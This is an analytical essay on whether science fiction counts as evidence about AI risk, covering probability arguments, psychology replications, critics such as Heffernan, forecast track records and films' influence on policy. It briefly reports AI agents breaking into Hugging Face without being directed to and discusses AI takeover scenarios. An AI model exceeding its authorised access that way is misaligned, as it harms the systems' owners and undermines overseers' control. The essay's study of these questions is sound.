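Suppose each claim has an 80% chance of being true, regardless of whether the others are true. The chance that all seven are true is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. A viewer could therefore find every step believable and still be wrong to expect the whole plot to happen.

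Yudkowsky has also warned against using this kind of calculation carelessly. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put the overall chance at 2%. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that once Trump had passed four of the six, prediction markets put his chances at 74%, while Silver's method would have given 25%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

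Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes. Forecasters forget to judge each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%. A long enough list can then make anything look impossible. The first mistake matters a good deal for the *Terminator* example, because an AI that already controls nuclear weapons and is fighting for its survival is more likely than most to use them. If the first claim has an 80% chance and each later one a 95% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the whole plot has a 59% chance.

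Some readers objected that multiplying probabilities is fine if the numbers are right, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project did it all the time. The multiplication is valid, but it gives only the probability of the plot someone has listed. The chance of an AI takeover could be well above 21%, because a takeover doesn't need nuclear weapons or a war, or well below it, because the 80% figure was invented.

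### When a story counts as testimony

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The existence of a film about an AI uprising is therefore evidence that an uprising is coming only if people would be more likely to make the film in a world where one was coming than in a world where one was not.

Suppose AI will one day rise up in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. If writers produce a film about an uprising in 90% of the worlds where one will happen and 90% of the worlds where none will, the film exists in 900 worlds, and 90 of those will have an uprising. The probability is still 10%, so the film should not change anyone's estimate. If writers are slightly better informed, and produce the film in 90% of the worlds that will have an uprising but only 80% of the others, it exists in 90 worlds that will have an uprising and 720 that won't.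 The probability then rises to 90 in 810, or about 11%.

| What somebody produces | Chance of it if an uprising is coming | Chance of it if not | Probability of an uprising, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film made because uprisings sell | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A film by slightly better informed writers | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| A considered forecast by someone with some insight | 60% | 30% | 18% |

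If each writer had reached the idea independently, the evidence from many films would accumulate. Ten films like the one in the second row would then raise the probability from 10% to about 27%. But writers watch one another's films and studios copy what has sold, so ten uprising films are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

An author's considered forecast deserves more weight than a plot, as assumed in the third row, because an author making a forecast is at least trying to be right. The two can also conflict. Frank Herbert was much less worried about computers in his guide to using them at home than in *Dune*, and the guide is better evidence of what he believed.

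Science fiction writers have a mixed record as forecasters. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) used research he had commissioned on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He judged that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either", and compared their performance to what one might expect of a reasonably thoughtful person trying something at random. The researchers scored only predictions made outside fiction, so the result doesn't show that the writers' plots were any guide to the future.

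A novel can contain better evidence than its plot if the writer interviews engineers and accurately describes what they are building. That evidence comes from the engineers, though, and would be just as good in a newspaper. A story could also help bring about what it describes, if readers set out to build it. In that case, the story's popularity would be some evidence about the future, whether or not the author had any insight.

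### A fallacy or a weak inference

"Logical fallacy" is too strong a term if it means that a story can never be evidence. Yudkowsky himself allows that Vinge's choices as an author deserve some weight. The usual mistake is to give a story too much weight, treating an invented event as if it had happened when it is at most a slight hint about what its author believed.

Tversky and Kahneman used "fallacy" in a more useful sense, for an error that most people would admit to once someone had explained it. It isn't clear that generalising from fictional evidence qualifies. Yudkowsky says some people see the point at once and laugh, while others keep defending their use of the film, but he doesn't say how many people react each way. Some of the defenders may only have meant to illustrate an idea, in which case they made no error.

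A reader's comment on the essay *Learning from counterfactuals* goes further and argues that fictional evidence can be treated just like real evidence, as long as people don't confuse what it refers to. The reader concedes most of the disagreement by adding that condition. *The Terminator* is excellent evidence about what Skynet does and fair evidence about what frightened audiences in 1984, but problems arise when someone applies it to a computer that a real government might build.

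### Does availability hold up?

Yudkowsky's explanation of why people treat stories as evidence depends partly on availability, the effect of examples that come easily to mind. Psychologists have found this effect less reliable than he assumed in 2007.

One classic result has been replicated. When people estimate whether certain letters occur more often as the first or the third letter of a word, they tend to say the first, apparently because words are easier to recall by their first letter. According to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, a 2016 study with about 2,900 participants found the same tendency, with a moderate effect size.

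Experiments on the feeling of ease have been much harder to replicate. In the original studies, from 1991, people who had to recall a few examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall many, supposedly because a short list is easier to produce. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed this research and put the average effect at practically zero after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. An earlier analysis had found a moderate effect, but two later attempts to repeat the original study failed, including one with 1,323 people. A few of the stronger results came from questions people knew little about, such as how expensive an unfamiliar shop was. Most people know little about future AI, so the effect could be stronger there, but nobody has shown this.

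The most relevant test concerns causes of death. A famous 1978 study concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as murder and tornadoes, because the media report them so often. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed that study and two later ones, one of which asked people how many deaths they could recall from sources including films and novels. The media greatly over-represented dramatic deaths in all three studies. But people's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 study, and the combined data favoured the hypothesis of no such bias. People seemed to rely on deaths among their friends and relatives, and to discount what they had seen in the media.

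Pachur's result is some evidence against Yudkowsky's explanation, since it suggests that people can have a dramatic example in mind and still not count it. But people who discount films about murder can rely on what has happened to people they know. Nobody knows anyone who has lived through an AI takeover, so people who discount films about one have no comparable experience to use. Pachur's result therefore can't settle whether films distort estimates about AI. It also doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument about what a story is worth as evidence, which would hold even if hardly anyone made the mistake of treating stories as evidence.

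### Hopeful stories

The same reasoning applies to stories in which AI turns out well. The android Data in *Star Trek* isn't evidence that machines will be friendly, just as Skynet isn't evidence that they will be hostile. Iain M. Banks's benevolent AIs don't show that people could live happily under machine rule, because Banks decided how his machines would behave. Frightening films can also give unwarranted reassurance, because the heroes of an uprising film often win. Screenwriters arrange this for the audience's sake, so it isn't evidence of who would win a real conflict.

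Yudkowsky's own forecasts have to meet the same standard. He complains that *The Matrix* makes people picture marching robots when they might consider "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers", meaning an AI that wins almost instantly with microscopic machines. That scenario is also vivid and specific, and the essay offers no evidence for it. Setting the films aside doesn't make it any more likely. Anyone who feared AI only because of *The Terminator*, or trusted it only because of R2-D2, should hold that view less strongly.

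## Rejecting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

Someone who has learned not to use stories as evidence can make the reverse mistake, and treat a claim's likeness to a story as evidence against it. People usually make this argument in a single remark, but it has three steps:

1. The claim resembles the plot of a film.
2. Films seldom come true.
3. The claim is therefore unlikely.

The second step is true of whole plots, since nobody expects the events of *The Terminator* to happen in order. The mistake is to apply it to a single claim within the plot. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, and one takeover in a thousand would follow the film. The plot then has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. Proving that it could never happen would lower the chance of a takeover only from 10% to about 9.99%.

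Opposite claims about AI can also both resemble films. The claim that AI will take over resembles *The Terminator*, and the claim that it never will resembles *Star Wars*, where R2-D2 remains a loyal helper. Resembling a film can't be enough to make a claim unlikely, because one of these two claims must be true.

We also can't judge the reasons for a claim by its resemblance to science fiction. In 1998 Hollywood released *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both about an object from space heading for Earth. Astronomers estimate the danger of a real impact by tracking asteroids and studying old craters. Neither method depends on the films, so a resemblance to *Armageddon* is no reason to doubt the estimates.

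A claim's resemblance to science fiction may be a slight reason to doubt it when a listener knows nothing else about it. Exciting claims spread whether or not they are true, so Bostrom's good-story bias is a reason to be wary of one that comes from a stranger. Once the listener can examine the stranger's reasons, the resemblance is no further reason for doubt.

### "Science fiction" as an objection

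In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the podcast No Priors that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He said this didn't help people, industry, society or governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He was objecting to the effects of the warnings, which doesn't settle whether they are true. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so he has a financial reason to want calmer talk, but that doesn't make him wrong. TechSpot reports that he also conceded it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the hopeful or the fearful view entirely.

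Some researchers make a more careful version of the complaint. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from the imagination of science fiction authors rather than the state of the technology. One said that vivid thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. That is a fair warning about how people choose topics, and people can accept it without calling the risk unreal. The researchers who interviewed students in Budapest noted that people can dismiss a risk because it reminds them of fiction.

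Comparing AI to fiction doesn't always dismiss the danger. In September 2026, the same month he played down Skynet, JD Vance told AI companies not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). He was accusing the companies of creating the danger they complained about, which makes little sense if the danger is imaginary.

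### Heffernan's case against literal readings

In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) makes a much fuller argument than the usual remark about films. She traces the fear of superintelligent machines to people in the field who read fiction literally, and she thinks the fear now hides damage the AI industry is already doing.

Heffernan's history begins with Alan Turing. In 1951 he wrote that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. But Butler had called the novel's chapters on machines an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". He was applying Darwin's theory to machines as a joke, and Heffernan thinks Turing missed it. In the 1960s Turing's wartime colleague Irving John Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last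 invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good noted that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Heffernan recommends reading such stories as comments on their own time. *R.U.R.*, for example, criticises factory owners who treat faster production as progress and workers as parts. She contrasts AI's prophets with climate scientists, who have spent decades measuring the harm that fossil fuels do. In her view, people who sincerely fear a rogue machine can't face the environmental and social damage that their industry causes, so they unconsciously displace their guilt onto an imaginary culprit.

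Much of this is useful. A reader who treats *R.U.R.* only as a forecast will miss what Čapek had to say about work. The harms Heffernan lists, such as surveillance, biased data and the concentration of wealth, are real whatever happens with superintelligence. Her history also gives a good reason to check technical arguments for unnoticed assumptions from novels.

This history doesn't show that the arguments are wrong, though. Turing argued for his prediction on the grounds that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Those reasons don't depend on his reference to *Erewhon*, and a critic can attack them directly. Good's remark likewise depends on the idea that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines. That idea may be false, or the improvement may be very slow, but neither possibility depends on whether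 Butler was joking.

Heffernan also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, saying that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. She objects that Hinton is projecting human violence onto machines. This is a proper objection because it addresses the analogy he relies on.

Her claim about displaced guilt is harder to test. She supports it by interpreting texts and offers no interviews or measurements to show what the believers are unconsciously avoiding. Even if she were right about their motives, the machines could still be dangerous.

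### Where a belief comes from

A woman watches a film about a fire in a tower block, checks her own building the next morning and finds the fire doors chained shut. The film prompted her to check, but the chained doors are her evidence of danger. A neighbour could correctly say that she only worried because of a film, but would be wrong to ignore her worry for that reason.

The origin of her belief does count against it if she would have held it whatever she found. Suppose she would be just as certain of a fire in a building with open doors, sprinklers and nothing that could burn. Her neighbours then can't learn anything about the building from her fear. They should set her opinion aside and rely on whatever else they know, but they can't take her poor reasoning as evidence that the building is safe.

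The test of an opinion about AI is whether it would change if the facts did. Others learn nothing about AI from the belief of someone who has expected a robot uprising since childhood and takes every AI success and every AI failure as a sign of it. The same is true of someone who would call the idea science fiction whatever AI systems did. Hinton has at least changed his mind on a related question. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has admitted his forecasts about AI and jobs were wrong. People can also now argue from what real systems have done, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face, without citing fiction.

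### How unlikely is unlikely enough

Some people reject the risk of human extinction from AI as speculation, without mentioning films. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* said "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". A week later the *Washington Post* described the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes both and argues that they ignore a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before we can disregard it. Price helped to found a Cambridge research centre on such risks, so he is defending his own field.

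Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. By Price's rough count, commercial aviation has one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everybody.

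By this standard, someone who calls a takeover unlikely because it sounds like a film has to say how unlikely it is, since even a 1% chance is 100,000 times Price's limit.

An obvious objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone demand precautions against any invented disaster that was bad enough. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But if those experts' estimates came from novels, his rule would magnify the error. The rule is a good reason to investigate a frightening claim before dismissing it, but it doesn't establish how likely the claim is or which precautions are worth taking.

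### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Heffernan also argues that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. This could be right even if the fear were well founded, because whether a warning distracts people is a separate question from whether it is true.

Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, make the charge more precise. They call a narrative "strong" if it gives AI humanlike or superhuman abilities, and "weak" if it describes systems that perform particular tasks, such as translation or face recognition. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google denied it, but the claim spread widely and, they suggest, even served as advertising, because one of the company's own engineers believed it. They worry that strong narratives push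 bias, false images and copyright out of public debate, and that rich people who believe them spend money on distant dangers when it could relieve present ones.

Bory and colleagues write that nobody can predict how AI will develop, so it makes no sense to rule out the distant dangers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly did not rule out a catastrophe in 2024, though it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

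Bory and colleagues' own evidence on policy is mixed. Officials and politicians often introduce AI in sweeping terms, and a draft report for the European Parliament compared it to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. But they find that the regulations themselves deal mostly with practical matters. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lists biometrics, education, public services and border control among its high-risk areas. The sweeping language evidently did not stop legislators from addressing ordinary harms.

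In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) also complains that popular narratives ignore acute problems, and proposes describing AI as a tool that people direct and society must govern. That description fits most present uses of AI, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in less well because nobody directed the agents to break in.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe reduce public concern about AI's present harms. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite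 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. The last column corrects for the number of comparisons, since some differences would look convincing by chance.

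| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Convincing after the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
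| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the idea of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The other differences were increases, though most were too uncertain to be strong evidence. In June, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

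This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the problem that worries Bory and colleagues, because people can rate every danger highly on a questionnaire, but ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after only a single reading, so years of such headlines could have a different effect. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was careful to say that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

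Hoes was less careful on social media, where she summed up the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes her and calls the phrase totally inappropriate. But it points out that if she was biased against worries about doom, her finding in their favour is more believable.

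Extinction may be a poor subject for holding public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on it have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They found that people become more concerned when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners who want public support have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms, but a message's effectiveness doesn't show whether it is true.

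### How the forecasts turned out

Past predictions can help test whether sounding like science fiction is a good reason to reject a claim about AI. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most people had expected too little progress. The public underestimated it the most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

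| Subject | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
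| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row refers to a set of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. He made the forecast in July 2025, and it was right. According to Todd, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus has long given technical reasons for doubting systems of this kind, so the phrase was probably not his whole case.

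Bory and colleagues made a broader dismissal in 2024, writing that strong AI "has only been material for science fiction" and that all existing systems were limited to particular domains. Strong AI in their sense, a machine with every human intellectual ability, still doesn't exist. But their description of existing systems is now outdated, because a single model can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems.

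Todd had argued in early 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, so the results fit the view he already held, and test scores are a narrow measure. Neither he nor most other forecasters expected large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now, and he says there have been none. Other reviews found forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at an earlier survey of 352 AI scientists, covering 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" overall.

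Plenty of futuristic predictions have failed. MGM advertised *2001: A Space Odyssey* by promising that everything in it could happen within three decades, as Heffernan recounts. By 2001, nobody had sent a crew to Jupiter or built a computer that could talk like HAL. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Nothing close to this had happened by that September, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critical forum post. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's forecast looks more premature than absurd. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

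These examples are not a random sample, so they can't show how often claims that sound like fiction come true. People remember the cases that support their view, as sceptics do with the trip to Jupiter. The forecasts are also about what AI can do and how soon, so a high score in mathematics doesn't show that a system will try to take control.

Hinton's best-known mistake shows why it helps to examine the claims in a prediction separately. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. He combined a claim about what machines could do with a claim about how hospitals would respond. AI has become useful in radiology, but Bolt reports that it has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs.

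## Fiction among AI developers and officials

Surveys find that fiction has little average effect on what the public believes about AI, but averages can hide its effect on the small number of people who build AI systems or write the rules for them. A single film could matter a great deal if a president watched it. Such influence is easy to exaggerate, though. An executive's favourite novel is evidence of their taste, but showing that it changed anything requires more, such as a decision they would probably not have made without reading it.

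### Researchers who helped to write the stories

Alan Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture, but this does not show that he got the idea of machines taking control from it.

Much of the influence between AI research and *2001: A Space Odyssey* ran from researchers to the film. Stanley Kubrick took advice from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and from I. J. Good, who had published his argument about an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, three years before the film came out. Any resemblance between HAL, the film's computer, and the machines that worry AI researchers is partly due to researchers' help in designing him. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, Minsky and Good make a breakthrough in the 1980s that leads to computers like HAL.

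Vernor Vinge was a novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that within 30 years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He said science fiction writers had noticed the problem early, because they could not write convincingly about a future shaped by minds greater than their own. He also cited Good's argument, so the essay may have persuaded readers through its technical reasoning, its storytelling or both.

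### Sam Altman and *Her*

The best-documented case among company leaders involves Sam Altman and the film *Her*. In 2023 he praised the film for predicting how people would interact with AI. On 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fluent spoken conversation, he posted only the word "her".

A week later Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in the film, said that Altman had asked her the previous September to be a voice of ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, and that ChatGPT's Sky voice sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied imitating her, saying it had cast another actress before approaching Johansson. The *Washington Post* reviewed records that supported OpenAI's account of the timing.

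*Her* clearly influenced how Altman presented the product, and very probably whom he wanted to voice it, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT talks because of the film. Apple had released its voice assistant, Siri, in 2011, two years before the film, and companies had commercial reasons to make voice assistants converse better.

### What other company leaders have read

Elon Musk borrows openly from fiction. He named SpaceX's rocket-landing ships after spacecraft in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and in 2018 called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". His company xAI named its chatbot Grok, a word from Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and said it had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In 2014 Musk brought up *The Terminator* when he told CNBC he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous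 technology.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has recommended the Culture novels as a hopeful picture of life after advanced AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed one of them, *The Player of Games*, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, though he also warned there against describing AI's future in a science fiction tone. His gloomier January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they had survived their own technological adolescence.

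These remarks are good evidence of what the three men like and how they explain themselves, but weaker evidence of why they build AI. Many people have read Banks and not gone on to start an AI company, and an executive has good reason to mention novels in which AI turns out well.

### Did they mistake warnings for plans?

The British science fiction writer Charles Stross thinks the influence is real and harmful. In a talk and an article in late 2023, he argued that technology billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they had grown up with. He said science fiction writers had written those stories to entertain, often with political assumptions their readers didn't notice, and never meant them as a guide to the future. He titled the talk after Alex Blechman's joke about a company proudly announcing that it had built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment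 Nexus*.

The joke doesn't fit the AI executives well. The Culture novels are mostly hopeful about AI, so admirers of Banks haven't mistaken a warning for a plan. Amodei used *Contact* as a warning, and Musk used *The Terminator* as one, though he later founded an AI company. *Her* is the closest match. Its hero falls in love with a product that is talking to thousands of other people and eventually leaves him. Altman reasonably admired the way people talk to the machine, but in the film this also causes the trouble.

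Stross's broader complaint, that these men take goals from entertainment and ignore its politics, has more support. The Culture has no money or companies, but its admirers in the AI industry have so far copied the names of its ships and not its economic system.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games connects to a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how the film reached President Ronald Reagan and what followed. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* adds the memories of people involved.

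Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to dinner at his parents' house. He told MEL Magazine that he telephoned Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening at Camp David, the presidential retreat. Reagan watched the film there on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

The following Wednesday, in a meeting about a new nuclear missile and arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to Kaplan, the question led to memos, studies and meetings, and eventually to a directive on 17 September 1984 that put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge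 of protecting the country's computers. Congress later took much of that power away because it didn't want a spy agency supervising civilian computers.

This is much better evidence than an executive's list of favourite books, because it includes dates, a question and an answer. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Kaplan calling it "a crazy story" and one of the big surprises of his research. But documents from the time show that officials were already working on the problem:

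- In November 1983 Lincoln Faurer, the NSA's director, reminded his staff that the agency had opened a computer security centre for the Defense Department "just over two years ago". His memo, *Computer Security Within NSA* (Faurer, 1983), says that the recent publicity made this a good moment to restate his commitment to the work.
- A draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), was circulating by early September 1983. The cover sheet describes it as a revision of a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications and doesn't mention the film.
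- Congress was looking into the subject separately. Testimony about the directive by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cites a House subcommittee's report on computer security from April 1984.

The cover sheet can also support Kaplan's account. The group revising the policy first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and the sheet says that adding computers to a policy on telecommunications had significantly changed its scope. One would expect this change if the president had just asked about hacking. However, the directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), attributes the change to new technology that had begun to erase the distinction between telecommunications and computer systems.

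Real hackers were also in the news that summer. The FBI had identified the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. The government would probably have extended its security policy to computers within a few years even without *WarGames*, but the film probably sped up the work and brought it to the president's attention.

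Its influence on Congress may have been more direct. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal anti-hacking laws watched clips from the film and heard it described as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law on hacking.

The most realistic part of the film came from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the research institute RAND, who had warned in 1967 that people would be able to break into networked computers. When the screenwriters asked him whether a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone, he said yes, because officers left connections open so they could work from home at weekends. Reagan was therefore reacting in part to a warning that specialists had been giving for 16 years.

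*WarGames* is also about a machine that can't tell a game from a war, but that part of the story had no visible effect on the directive. The 1983 draft covers interception and unauthorised access, and does not address how much control of nuclear weapons to give a computer. Mark Weinberg, an aide who watched the film with Reagan, told MEL Magazine that it reinforced the president's commitment to getting rid of nuclear weapons. But he said films had not shaped Reagan's policy on those weapons or on the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his opinions long before.

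### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later another president, Joe Biden, spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain, an AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) includes this detail. The Associated Press published the report on the morning of 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order requiring the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government.

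President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Reed was joking about a president who was already worried, but within two days Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity, the film's rogue AI, had "helped inspire Biden to sign an executive order". Fortune based this claim on the same remark.

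The rest of the Associated Press report describes how the order came about. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet at two more. In June, before the film opened in American cinemas in July, he met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. Aides had shown him fake images of himself and his dog, and he had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien connect these fakes, not the film, to his interest in labelling AI-generated content. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media.

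Biden would almost certainly have signed an order like this one without seeing the film. It may have made the danger more vivid to him, but nobody has identified a provision that it added or changed. The case that *WarGames* influenced policy is stronger, because Reagan asked a question that his officials then had to answer.

### Officials in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent case involves *AI 2027*, a forecast that narrates the arrival of superhuman AI month by month, with invented companies and events. In May 2025 JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. *AI 2027* is meant as a serious forecast, so it isn't fiction in the way that *WarGames* is. Vance's remark also isn't evidence that it changed any of his decisions.

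The clearest prompts for lawmakers in 2026 were real events. In July, American legislators introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI models at short notice. Semafor reported it in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill's "kill switch" might have come from a film, but the incident explains the timing. Reagan had needed a film to picture a computer break-in, but these legislators could read about a real one. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that some members of Congress were "jolted awake" in September when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

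### Can statistics detect the influence?

Individual cases can't show whether films influence policy in general. Mateo Sanguino (2025), in *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, tried to measure this influence with yearly counts of AI films, research papers and laws. The Pygmalion effect is the tendency of expectations to fulfil themselves, as when pupils do better because their teachers expect them to.

The study first compares the number of AI films released each year since 1950 with the number of papers on AI, and finds that the two are closely correlated (an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is weak evidence of influence, because any two quantities that have grown since 1950 will tend to be correlated.

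It then uses a Granger test, which asks whether the past values of one series help to predict another. To test whether films predict laws, a researcher would fit an equation like this one:

laws this year = a + b × laws last year + c × films last year + error

Films are said to "Granger-cause" laws if films and past laws together predict laws clearly better than past laws alone. The name is misleading, because the test detects useful predictors rather than causes. Christmas card sales, for example, help predict Christmas without causing it. A third factor, such as a breakthrough in AI, could also lead to films quickly and to laws more slowly, so the films would predict the laws without causing them. Mateo Sanguino acknowledges that the test doesn't establish causation.

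The study reports that films predict laws, whether the equation includes one past year or two. It suggests that films influence voters, who influence politicians. But the published counts don't support the reported result. Repeating the calculation with those counts produces the study's numbers only when the test uses laws to predict films. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, under the study's version of the test.

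| Test | One past year | Two past years |
|---|---|---|
| Films predict laws, as published | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Films predict laws, recalculated | 68% | 28% |
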